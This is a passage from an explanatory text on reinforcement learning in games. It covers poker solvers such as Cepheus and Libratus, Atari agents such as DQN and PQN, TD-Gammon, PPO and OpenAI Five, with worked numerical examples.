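Heads-up limit hold'em is two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. It has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, too many for the computers of 2007, so Zinkevich and colleagues sorted similar hands into ten groups in each of the four betting rounds. They based the groups on the chance of winning, with a bonus for hands whose prospects could still change a lot. This left 57 million information sets. After two billion iterations of CFR, the strategy's exploitability within this simplified game was only 2.2 thousandths of a bet per hand.

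That figure assumes an opponent restricted to the same groups. Once researchers could measure exploitability in the full game, the results were much worse. The table gives figures that Bowling and colleagues report for programs from their university, in thousandths of a big blind per game. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, and a player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 thousandths per game. Cepheus is the nearly perfect program that Bowling and colleagues built.

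| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

Polaris narrowly won a match against professional players in 2008, although the right opponent could have taken 235 units per game from it. The 2009 version of Hyperborean lost less to Cepheus than its predecessors did but was easier to exploit. Results against strong opponents are therefore a poor guide to how much a program could lose in the worst case.

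To build the poker program Cepheus, Bowling and colleagues stopped grouping similar hands and merged only those that differ by a swap of suits. This merging loses nothing because no suit is worth more than another in poker. It left 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets. Storing the strategy and the regrets would have taken 262 terabytes, but compression reduced this to less than 11 terabytes.

They also used CFR+, a variant that resets every negative total to zero. In the worked example, folding would enter the third round with a total of 0 instead of −2. If folding then proved better than the mixture by 1, CFR+ would start using it at once, while ordinary CFR would not, because folding's total would still be −1. The computation went through the whole game 1,579 times in 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. Because the program had the rules and the odds, it could calculate averages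 exactly instead of estimating them from millions of samples per entry.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". They imagine a person who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and always makes the best possible reply to Cepheus. Luck in a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so after these roughly 61 million hands the person could be 95% sure of being ahead only if Cepheus was losing more than about one thousandth of a big blind per hand. Its exploitability is just under that limit.

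A simple method can play a small game like Leduc hold'em well. Kelidari and colleagues trained an ordinary table by self-play and matched it against a nearly optimal CFR strategy. The table lost only 0.085 per hand on average, compared with about 0.78 for random play. A standard method with neural networks lost 0.71, but they hadn't tuned it for the game, so the results are better evidence of how well the table plays than of how well networks can play.

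### No-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em a player can bet any amount up to everything they have. *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* gives the number of decision points in the two-player version as 10¹⁶¹, which is close to the number of legal positions in Go. The program Libratus played this version without a neural network. In January 2017 it beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands, as Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. It won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, according to The Gradient's *Libratus*.

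Libratus first solved a simplified game with fewer bet sizes and grouped hands. The solution was a "blueprint", detailed for the early betting rounds and rough for the later ones. When play reached a later round, the program built and solved a finer version of the rest of the hand. The right play there depends on which cards the opponent might hold, and that depends on how both players would have bet earlier with other cards. The program therefore could not treat the rest of the hand as a separate game, as a chess program can with a board position, so Brown and Sandholm made each new solution fit the blueprint for the other parts of the game.

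Pluribus extended the approach to six players in 2019 and beat professionals over 10,000 hands. Computing its blueprint strategy took eight days on one 64-core server. With more than two players, CFR is not guaranteed to produce a strategy that is hard to beat, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength comes from its results against professionals.

Much of no-limit poker's size comes from differences that hardly matter. The best response to a bet of 101 chips is nearly the same as to a bet of 100, and a pair of nines plays much like a pair of eights. Merging such cases reduces accuracy slightly, and a finer search during play recovers some of it. A hand also has only four betting rounds, so by the last one the remaining game is small enough to solve in seconds.

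### Memorised sequences in Atari games

The Atari 2600 has no source of true randomness, and in the standard simulator a game that starts the same way and receives the same joystick movements always plays out the same way. A program called the Brute exploited this without using the screen to choose its actions. It stored the action sequences it had tried in a tree, along with the points each had earned. It mostly repeated the best sequence so far and occasionally tried something different. On many games, its scores rivalled those of programs that had learned to react to the game.

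In 2018, Machado and colleagues recommended a change to the simulator that makes memorising much less useful. At each frame, the simulated console has a 25% chance of ignoring the new action and repeating the previous one. If a memorised sequence changes action 100 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. The Brute's scores fell sharply, because a single delayed jump could lead to a situation for which the program had no stored actions. A program that reacts to the screen can correct for the delay.

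Go-Explore (2021) made better use of exact repetition. It kept an archive of the situations it had reached, shrinking each screen to a tiny picture with a few shades of grey and treating identical pictures as one entry. It then repeatedly picked an entry, restored the saved state of the console, tried random actions from there and added any new situations to the archive. This worked very well in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb, jump and fetch a key before earning any points, which random play from the start almost never achieves. But the resulting sequences were as fragile as the Brute's, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate them and practise with randomly repeated actions.

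### What Go and Dota 2 lack

These methods are of little use for full-board Go. Late in a game, the board often divides into regions that no longer affect one another, and mathematicians have found exact rules for some of these endings, much as they have for Nim. Earlier in the game, the regions interact, and a ladder can make a fight in one corner depend on stones in the opposite corner.

A proof by search is also infeasible for Go. The proofs for checkers and Othello both examined far more positions than the square root of the total number. For Go, the square root of the number of legal positions is about 10⁸⁵, which is 100,000 times the number of atoms in the observable universe. Endgame tables fail because stones accumulate. With only ten empty points left, there are still about 4 × 10¹²⁴ ways to arrange the stones, although many are illegal. Merging similar positions is much riskier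 than merging similar poker hands, because a single stone can decide whether a large group lives.

The number of possible positions in Dota 2 doesn't shrink towards the end of a game either, because heroes return after they die and both bases keep producing new units. A memorised sequence of actions is useless against opponents who vary their play. CFR would need a table entry for every history that a player can tell apart from the others. In limit hold'em a history consists of a few cards and bets, but in Dota 2 it can contain 20,000 observations with about 16,000 numbers in each. Poker programmers could group hands by their chance of winning, but nobody has found a comparably simple measure for grouping Dota 2 histories.

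## How a network replaces the value table: Atari

### How one update changes many states

In Fern's grid, one update to a formula with shared parameters changed the estimates for many states, improving some and worsening others. A smaller example shows how later updates can undo earlier ones, and how a network can fit values that a simpler formula cannot.

In a simplified version of *Pong*, each player moves a bat up and down to return a ball. Two features, x and y, describe a state. x is 1 when the bat is level with the ball and falls to 0 as they move apart. y is 1 when the ball is on the player's side of the screen and 0 when it is on the opponent's side. Returning the ball is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The estimated value of a state is V = w₁x + w₂y, and both weights start at 0.

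Suppose the program first visits state A, in which the ball has arrived and the bat is level with it. The true value is 1 and the estimate is 0, so the error is 1. With the same update rule as in Fern's grid and a learning rate of 0.25, both weights become 0.25, and the estimate for A rises to 0.5. In state B, the bat is slightly off the ball's line and the true value is 0.6. The same update raises the estimate for B from 0 to 0.45, even though the program has never visited B.

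In state C the ball has arrived and the bat is far away, so the player is about to lose the point. The estimate for C should fall, but it rises to 0.25 because C has the same y as A. When the program later visits C, the error is −1.25, and the update lowers w₂ to −0.0625. That improves the estimate for C but also lowers the estimate for A from 0.5 to 0.19.

| State | x | y | True value | Estimate after visiting A | Estimate after then visiting C |
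|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ball here, bat level | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| B: ball here, bat slightly off | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| C: ball here, bat far away | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| D: ball far away, bat level | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

More visits to A, B and C would eventually bring the weights to w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, which give the exact values of all three states. But these weights give state D a value of 2, twice the highest possible reward. No pair of weights fits all four states, because the bat's position matters only when the ball is near. A table would not have this conflict, but it would contain no information about B until the program visited it.

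A neural network with two hidden units (units in a middle layer) can fit all four. The first unit outputs x + y − 1 and the second outputs y − x, with any negative result replaced by 0. The value is the first output minus the second, which gives the required 1, 0.6, −1 and 0. The first unit acts as a feature for "the ball is here and the bat is in place", and a network can find features of this kind during training.

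### TD-Gammon

The backgammon program TD-Gammon was the first famous success of a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces around a board. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, estimates that the game has more than 10²⁰ states, too many for a table. Deep search doesn't work either, because there are 21 different dice rolls with about 20 legal moves for each, which gives every turn roughly 420 branches, more than in Go.

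Tesauro's network takes in a description of the board and outputs estimated chances of four results: a normal win or a double-value win for either side. To choose a move, the program scores every position it could reach and picks the best one. It plays both sides, and after every turn it changes the weights by

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ∇Yₖ

Yₜ is one of the network's outputs for the position at turn t. The difference in brackets is the change in the estimate from one turn to the next, which the program treats as an error in the earlier estimate. ∇Yₖ lists how much the output for position k would change if each weight changed slightly, and the sum runs over all positions so far in the game. The parameter λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction earlier positions receive. With λ = 0.7, the position one turn back gets 0.7 of it and the position two turns back gets 0.49.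 At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁.

The first networks received only the number of pieces at each location. They began with random weights, and their early games lasted hundreds or thousands of turns, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play. But after 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units reached a strong intermediate level. It played as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program by Tesauro that had learned from expert games and used hand-designed features. Even if the 200,000 games had averaged 1,000 positions each, training would have covered at most one in 500 billion of the game's states.

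Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the input, and the program played almost as well as the best human players. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three experts in 1991, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against a former world champion by one point. Tournament players gave up a standard opening move after the program rated another move higher.

The program played this well even though its value estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, and good moves often depend on much smaller differences in value. Tesauro attributes this to how the network generalises. The positions a player can choose between are all one move from the current position, so they look alike and the network makes nearly the same error on each. If three positions are worth 0.20, 0.23 and 0.25 and the network overrates each by 0.1, it still ranks them correctly.

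The dice also helped by leading the program into a wide range of positions and ensuring that even random play eventually finished a game. They made the values smoother too, since a small change in position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly. Attempts to repeat the success in chess, Go and checkers did less well. In the lecture *DQN and Atari Games*, Parr (2025) recounts that researchers spent 20 years trying to combine neural networks with reinforcement learning in other domains, and often ended up with bad policies or weights that grew towards infinity. Most of the field went back to linear formulas and hand-made features.

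### From screen images to joystick actions

DeepMind revived the approach with the deep Q-network, or DQN. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) first applied it to seven Atari games, and a larger version followed in 2015 with 49 games. The program received the screen, the score, the set of possible actions and a signal when a game ended. It used the same network design and settings for every game but trained a separate set of weights for each.

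Before the network processes a screen, the program converts it to greyscale, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels. The program then stacks the last four of these images to capture movement, so the input is 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers.

The first layers are convolutional, which means they slide small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the results. In the first layer of the 2013 network, each filter covers 8 by 8 pixels in all four images and moves four pixels at a time, which gives 20 × 20 = 400 positions. Each filter has 256 weights and a bias and uses the same ones at every position, so if training makes it detect a ball moving left, it does so anywhere on the screen. Later layers combine these outputs over larger areas.

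The 2013 network has two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 256 units, and one output for each action, with 4 to 18 actions depending on the game. Each output is the Q value of its action, so a single pass through the network gives the values of all the actions. The 2015 version added a third convolutional layer and more units.

With 18 actions, the 2013 network has about 680,000 parameters and the 2015 network about 1.7 million. If each of the 28,224 input numbers can be any of 256 shades of grey, there are about 10⁶⁷⁹⁷⁰ possible inputs. There are far too few parameters to store a separate value for each input, so each parameter has to be useful for a vast number of screens.

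### Training on remembered moves

DQN's training repeats the following steps.

1. The program computes the Q values for the current stack of images. It usually takes the action with the highest value, but with probability ε it picks an action at random. In the 2013 experiments, ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed there.
2. It stores the images, the action, the reward and the next images in a replay memory that holds the most recent million experiences.
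3. It draws 32 stored experiences at random.
4. For each one it computes the target y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′;θ⁻), or just y = r if the game ended there.
5. It takes one gradient step to reduce the squared error (y − Q(s,a;θ))².

The symbol θ (theta) stands for the network's current weights and θ⁻ for an older copy, used by the target network. The gradient step treats y as a fixed number and changes only θ. The 2015 version copied θ to θ⁻ every 10,000 steps. The program also counts every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1. This lets the same learning rate work for games with very different scores, but it removes the difference between small and large rewards.

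Replay memory lets the program learn from each experience many times. Because consecutive screens are nearly identical, a random sample of old ones also gives more varied training examples. The memory also weakens a feedback loop that Mnih and colleagues describe. If moving left looks best, the program spends most of its time on the left of the screen and trains mainly on what happens there. When its estimates change and moving right looks better, the training data shift to the right, and the shared weights lose some of what they had captured about the left.

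The target network addresses a different feedback loop. An update that raises Q(s,a) often raises the values for the next screen too, because the two screens look alike. If the target were computed with the same weights, it would rise along with the estimate, and each update would move the target again. The target is instead computed with an older copy of the weights, which stays fixed for thousands of steps.

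Parr reproduces a test of both parts on five games. The figures are game scores after a shortened training run of 10 million frames.

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| *Enduro* | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| *River Raid* | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| *Seaquest* | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| *Space Invaders* | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

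Replay raised scores more than the target network did in four of the five games, and using both gave the highest score in all five. A network trained with the plain Q-learning rule hardly learned *Breakout*, so sharing parameters was not enough by itself.

### Results on 49 games

*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that DQN beat earlier learning methods in 43 of the 49 games. In more than half of the games, it reached over 75% of the level of a professional human games tester. On this scale, random play counts as 0% and the tester's play as 100%, so if random play scores 100 points and the tester scores 1,100, a program needs 850 points to reach 75%. DQN passed the 75% mark in 29 games, though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these as games in which it exceeded human-level performance.

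In *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it and cleared bricks from there. The benefit of digging the tunnel comes only later, so the values of the early moves had to include rewards many steps away. Bootstrapping can carry later rewards back to earlier moves, as it did from square 2 to square 1 in the three-square game.

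DQN's average performance does not show how much its results varied between games. It far exceeded the human tester in some games but scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first reward is distant. Part of its success may also have come from memorisation.

### Why the values can diverge

The proof that Q-learning converges with a table doesn't apply to a network. Shared parameters can even make the estimates grow without limit, as an example with one weight shows.

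Suppose a formula gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 ends the game, and every reward is 0. Both true values are therefore 0, and the formula is correct only when w = 0. Let w start at 1, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. In state 1 the estimate is 1 but the target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the update raises w to 1.08, which also raises the target. Every update in state 1 multiplies w by 1.08, so after 100 updates w is about 2,200.

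In state 2, by contrast, the target is 0, so each update shrinks w by multiplying it by 0.6. A program that plays complete games visits both states equally often, so w shrinks towards 0. But if the training data contain seven visits to state 1 for every visit to state 2, w grows without limit, by about 3% per round of eight updates (1.08⁷ × 0.6 ≈ 1.03).

The divergence requires three conditions, which researchers call the "deadly triad". The first is function approximation, because in a table, raising the entry for state 1 would not change the entry for state 2. The second is bootstrapping, which means using the program's own estimates to set its targets. If the program used the final result of the game instead, the target would always be 0. The third is off-policy learning, which means learning from data that another policy produced. This is how the visits can become unbalanced.

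The best-known example, from *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995), has seven states and eight weights, and again every reward is 0. The first six states have the estimates 2w₁ + w₈, 2w₂ + w₈ and so on, and the seventh has w₇ + 2w₈. The program evaluates a policy that always moves to the seventh state, but its data come from a policy that visits all seven equally often. If w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1, the first six estimates are 3 and the seventh is 12. With γ = 0.99, the target in every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The errors of 8.88 in the first six states raise w₈, while the error of −0.12 in the seventh barely lowers it. One round of updates raises the seventh estimate, and so every target, by more than it raises the other six estimates. The weights keep growing, even though setting them all to 0 would give the right values.

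TD-Gammon avoided one ingredient because it learned from games played by its current policy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, Gordon proved that in a basic version of TD-Gammon's learning rule with linear formulas, the weights may keep oscillating but can't leave a bounded region. DQN has all three ingredients. Its replay memory adds to the third, since the stored experiences come from many older policies, but removing the memory made the scores collapse. Stability therefore depends on the variety of the data and how fast the targets move, as well as on how far the data are from the current policy. Neither replay nor the target network guarantees that learning will be stable.

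### Overestimated values and units that stop learning

Q-learning can also overestimate values without diverging. The target contains the largest of several estimates, which is often too high by chance. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The larger of the two is +1 in three cases out of four, so on average it is 0.5. With 18 actions the average is almost 1. Bootstrapping then passes this excess on to earlier states.

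If the program overrated all actions equally, its choices wouldn't change, as in TD-Gammon, but uneven errors can make a bad action look best. Double Q-learning addresses this by using one set of estimates to pick the action and another to give its value. In the example with two actions, if the errors in the two sets are independent, the second estimate averages 0, the correct value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) applied the idea to DQN, using the current network to pick the action and the target network to give its value. The target network is an older copy of the current one, so their errors are related, and the method reduces the overrating but doesn't remove it. *Rainbow* (2017) combined double Q-learning with five other extensions of DQN and achieved the best Atari results at the time, both in final score and in the amount of experience needed.

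A network may also become less able to learn as training goes on, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In supervised learning the right answers stay the same, but in DQN the targets change throughout training, so the network must repeatedly fit new values to familiar screens. One cause is the type of hidden unit DQN uses, which outputs its weighted sum if this is positive and 0 otherwise. A large update can push the bias so low that the sum is negative for every screen. The unit then always outputs 0, and slightly changing its weights doesn't affect the error, so gradient steps don't change them. The unit stays inactive unless changes in earlier layers reactivate it. A network with many inactive units has fewer features left for fitting new targets. Some researchers periodically reset part of the network to random weights and let it relearn from the replay memory.

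### Learning without replay memory or a target network

Newer methods work without DQN's two main stabilisers. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simplified method called PQN, for "parallelised Q-network". The program plays many copies of a game at once, trains on the resulting moves and then discards them. The copies are at different points in the game, so the examples are varied without a store of old ones. The data also come from a recent policy, although PQN is still off-policy because it explores with random actions while estimating the values of the best ones.

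PQN uses layer normalisation to keep the values stable. For each input, the program subtracts the average of a layer's outputs from each one, then divides by their standard deviation. This limits the overall size of the features that reach the next layer. In the one-weight example, the trouble began because state 2's feature was twice as large as state 1's, so each update moved the target further than the estimate. Normalisation prevents one state from having much larger features than another, whichever policy produced the data.

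Gallici and colleagues proved that the expected updates move the weights towards a stable solution if the normalised layer is wide enough and training includes a small penalty on large weights. In tests on Baird's example, normalisation and the penalty together stopped the divergence, mostly because of the normalisation. The proof assumes that the distribution of training states stays fixed, but that distribution changes as a program's play improves. A stable solution may also have inaccurate values. In the Atari experiments, PQN used normalisation without the penalty that the proof requires.

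PQN also changes the target. DQN looks one step ahead before it relies on an estimate, while PQN blends targets that look different numbers of steps ahead:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ[λRₜ₊₁ + (1 − λ) max Q(sₜ₊₁,a′)]

With λ = 0, this is the ordinary Q-learning target, and with λ = 1, it uses the actual rewards until the recorded sequence of moves ends. A value of 0.65 worked best on ten selected Atari games.

On the full set of 57 games, PQN matched Rainbow's median score using somewhat more experience but about one-fiftieth of the computing time per game. When Gallici and colleagues gave PQN a replay memory of a million experiences, it reached the same final scores but took about six times as long to train. So a network can learn values without replay if the program can run many copies of the game with little computation. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) builds on PQN and redesigns the layers that process the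 screen.

### When good features are not enough

A network that can represent accurate values may still need an enormous amount of experience to learn them. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, 2019) proves that this is sometimes true even when the program already has good features.

A compact formula can give nearly correct values everywhere and still take a long time to learn. Suppose a game has 20 moves with two choices each, and only one of its 1,048,576 possible endings wins. A designer can describe each ending by a list of feature values, chosen so that any two lists have almost nothing in common. The number of features needed grows with the number of moves, far more slowly than the number of endings. One setting of the formula's weights then gives a value close to 1 for the winning ending and close to 0 for all the others. But because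 the lists have so little in common, a program that tries an ending and gets 0 learns almost nothing about the rest. It may have to try most of the endings, and each extra move doubles their number.

The small error in the formula matters because, as Du found, some problems are easy with a perfect representation and exponentially harder with one that is merely good. Even a perfect formula is not always enough. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) covers problems in which a linear formula gives the exact value of every action under the best policy. ("MDP" stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards.) In the proof, one good action is hidden among so many that a program with too few trials will probably miss it. In Fern's grid, the values of three squares were enough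 to work out all the others, but only if somebody could supply those three. A program that learns from play receives only rewards, which may provide very little information about the values until it has already played well.

These results describe the worst case, and most games that people enjoy are easier to learn. *Pong* gives a point every few seconds, and a bat slightly out of line is nearly as good as one in the right place, so both the rewards and the features can guide learning. *Montezuma's Revenge* is much closer to the game with one winning ending. PQN's results fit this division. It reached human level in 40 of the 57 Atari games and fell short mainly in those where rewards are hard to find, which Gallici and colleagues attribute to its simple random exploration.

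The theory offers no practical way to tell in advance which kind of game a program faces. Tesauro expected learning to be harder in chess and Go than in backgammon, because in those games similar positions can have very different results under perfect play, and the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it.

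## How a network replaces the policy table: Dota 2 and Stratego

DQN's network outputs a value for each action, of which there are at most 18 in the Atari games, and the program usually takes the action with the highest value. A policy network instead outputs a probability for each action, and the program picks its next action at random according to those probabilities. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and less likely if it turned out worse.

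This suits a game like Dota 2, where a hero has thousands of possible actions. The network can build an action from parts, such as what to do and which unit to target, and give each part its own probabilities. If each action had a separate value instead, the program would have to compare all the combinations. A policy network can also randomize its actions, which good play with hidden information often requires. Policy methods also handle long delays before a reward more easily. Basic Q-learning carries a reward back one move per update, as in the three-square game, and a game of Dota 2 has about 20,000 moves. Policy methods usually credit an action with rewards from many later moves, although Q-learning can also look further ahead, as PQN does.

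Berner and colleagues considered Q-learning and several other methods early in the OpenAI Five project, and a policy method was the first to make progress. They didn't compare the methods in detail, so the policy method's success doesn't prove that Q-learning would have failed.

### The policy gradient

Policy methods change the network's weights in the direction

E[∇ log π(a|s) · A(s,a)]

π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. ∇ log π(a|s) lists how much the logarithm of this probability would change if each weight changed slightly, so moving the weights in that direction makes the action more likely. The advantage A(s,a) is Q(s,a) minus the value of the state, or how much better the action is than the policy's average choice there. E stands for the average over the states and actions that occur when the program plays with its current policy.

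Suppose a hero can attack or retreat, and the network gives each action a score of 0. To get probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum, so each action starts at 50%. The hero attacks, and the advantage is 2. ∇ log π is 0.5 for the attack score and −0.5 for the retreat score. With a learning rate of 0.5, the attack score becomes 0.5 and the retreat score becomes −0.5, which raises the probability of attacking to 73%.

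The logarithm corrects for how often the program tries each action. If a hero attacks 1% of the time, the program has few chances to learn about attacking, but ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π, so each of those rare updates is 100 times larger than it would be with ∇π alone.

The program doesn't know the true advantage, so it estimates it with a value function V, often a second output of the same network. At each step it computes the error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is positive when things went better than expected. It then adds up the errors from that step onwards, giving later ones less weight:

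Aₜ ≈ δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

This is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), and λ has much the same role as in TD-Gammon. The program still learns values, but it uses them to train the policy rather than to choose moves.

### Limiting each update with clipping

The policy gradient is correct only for the policy that produced the data. After a large update the program plays differently, and the old games no longer show how good its actions are. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a method, usually shortened to PPO, that takes several gradient steps on the same data but removes the incentive to move far from the old policy. Training tries to raise

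E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)]

ρ (rho) is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" moves ρ to the nearest end of the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε if it falls outside. ε is a setting, often 0.2. The table shows an action whose old probability was 0.10.

| Advantage | New probability | ρ | ρA | Clipped version | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
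| +2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| −2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −3 | −2.4 | −3 |

In the second row, the action was good and its probability has already risen by half. Raising it further would leave the result at 2.4, so this example no longer affects the weights. The same happens in the third row, where the action was bad and its probability has already halved. In the last row, a bad action has become more likely, perhaps because an update for another state changed the shared weights. Taking the smaller number keeps the unclipped −3, so training can still lower the action's probability.

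Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. With ε = 0.2, PPO averaged 0.82. Without clipping it averaged −0.39, largely because the policy on one task became much worse than random. On 49 Atari games, PPO beat a more complicated method called ACER in most games when scores were averaged over all of training, but ACER won more games on final scores.

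### What OpenAI Five's network receives and returns

OpenAI Five reads numbers directly from the game at every fourth frame, including the position, health and attack strength of up to 189 units. When an enemy hero disappears from view, the program keeps the last numbers it had for that hero. Berner and colleagues used numbers instead of screen images because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. A human player could get all the same information, but would have to click around the map and menus to find it. The program reacts to events in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for people in simple laboratory tests.

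The numbers pass through several layers into an LSTM ("long short-term memory"), a layer that also receives its own output from the previous step. It learns what to keep and discard, so it can store clues such as where an enemy was heading a minute ago. The LSTM has 4,096 units and contains 84% of the network's parameters. Five copies of the network, all with the same weights, control the five heroes. Each copy has its own memory and an input that identifies its hero.

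The network then composes an action from up to four parts:

- The main action, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell. The program supports up to 30 and removes those that are impossible at the moment, which left about eight to choose from in the games against the world champions.
- A target among the 189 units.
- A point on a 9-by-9 grid around the hero or target, for actions aimed at a place.
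- A delay of zero to three frames.

Together these allow 30 × 189 × 81 × 4 = 1,837,080 combinations, although many are invalid. With a single set of outputs for each part, the network would need only 30 + 189 + 81 + 4 = 304 outputs, but some parts needed more than one set. For example, teleporting across the map has its own outputs for choosing a target, because it is so rare that its training signal would otherwise have been lost among those of ordinary attacks and spells.

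### Rewards and opponents in training

Winning was worth 5 points to each hero. The extra rewards covered events that human players generally consider good or bad. For example, a hero lost 1 point for dying and gained 0.006 for each piece of gold, so 1,000 gold early in the game was worth more than winning. Berner and colleagues subtracted the other team's average reward, so that a hero gained nothing when both teams did equally well. They also shrank the extra rewards as the game went on, because heroes become much more powerful and would otherwise earn most of their points near the end. Early in training, each hero mostly kept its own rewards, which made basic skills easier to learn. Later, the heroes shared them to encourage teamwork.

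These extra rewards sped up learning. In a small test with rewards only for winning and losing, the program still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but it needed much more experience. A trained agent that counted rewards over about the next three minutes also improved when Berner and colleagues made it look six to twelve minutes ahead.

The program played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older versions, which made it less likely to lose the ability to beat earlier strategies. The heroes and their equipment varied at random so that training covered many kinds of game.

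PPO needs recent data, unlike DQN, which can learn from a large store of old moves. At first, OpenAI Five trained on games only after they ended. By then the data could be several hours old, and the resulting updates were often useless or harmful. The final system sent data for training after every 34 seconds of play. In small tests, using each piece of data two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning.

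### Keeping the network when the game changed

The makers of Dota 2 regularly change its rules, and Berner and colleagues kept adding inputs and actions to their network. Retraining from scratch after every change would have taken too long, so they modified the trained network more than twenty times in ten months, a process they called surgery.

Suppose a unit computes 2x and we add an input y. If the new weight starts at 0, the unit computes 2x + 0y, and the network plays exactly as before. Training can then change the 0 if y turns out to be useful. This didn't work when OpenAI doubled the size of the LSTM, because new units that all started at 0 would have received identical updates and remained copies of each other. OpenAI gave the new weights small random values instead. It introduced new actions in a few training games at first and then in more, because a badly used new action could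 force the program to relearn its whole strategy.

Surgery let them move to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against the world champions. But it seems to have left the network weaker than it could have been. They later trained a new network from scratch on the final version for two months, and it won over 98% of its games against the original.

### Matches against professionals

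OpenAI Five lost two games to professional teams at a major tournament in August 2018. Its two wins over the world champions, a team called OG, took 38 and 21 minutes.

The match used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. Two teams of five can be drawn from 17 heroes in 4,900,896 ways, which is few enough for a table, and Berner and colleagues stored the network's estimated chance of winning for each. A separate program used the table to pick heroes, assuming that the human team would always make the best reply. The result shows that a learned policy can beat the best players in a restricted game when it makes most of the decisions and scripts and a table handle some of the others, but the match didn't test how well the policy would play with the other 100 heroes.

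DeepMind's AlphaStar reached professional level in the strategy game StarCraft II at about the same time. It also combined an LSTM with policy learning, but it learned partly from human games. During training, its value function received information about the whole map, including what was hidden from the policy. AlphaStar trained in a league where some agents were trained to find weaknesses in others, rather than mostly playing against itself.

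### Bluffing and cycles

In chess or Go, the best move depends only on the position, but in a game with hidden information it also depends on what the player would have done with different hidden pieces. A small bluffing game with invented payoffs shows why.

A player has a hidden piece that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The player can leave it in place, which earns 0, or advance it towards an enemy piece. If it advances, the opponent can retreat, which earns the player 0.5, or attack, which earns the player 1 if the piece is strong and −1 if it is weak. The player always advances a strong piece and has to decide how often to bluff by advancing a weak one.

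| How often the weak piece advances | Opponent's best reply | Player's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Always retreat | 0.25 |
| One time in three | Attacking and retreating are equally good | 0.33 |
| Always | Always attack | 0 |

If the player never bluffs, the opponent retreats whenever a piece advances, and the strong piece earns only 0.5. Occasional bluffs give the opponent a reason to attack, so the value of advancing a strong piece depends on what the player does with a weak one. The bluffs must also be random, because an opponent who could predict them would attack the weak piece and retreat from the strong one.

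Simple self-play may never find the right mixture. If the player never bluffs, the opponent learns to retreat. The player then learns to bluff every time, the opponent learns to attack, the player stops bluffing, and the cycle repeats. Counterfactual regret minimisation solves this in poker by averaging the strategies from all rounds. That is easy with a table, but averaging the weights of many networks doesn't generally average their strategies. Playing against older versions helps because a policy that beats only the latest opponent loses to some of the others.

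### Stratego and Ataraxos

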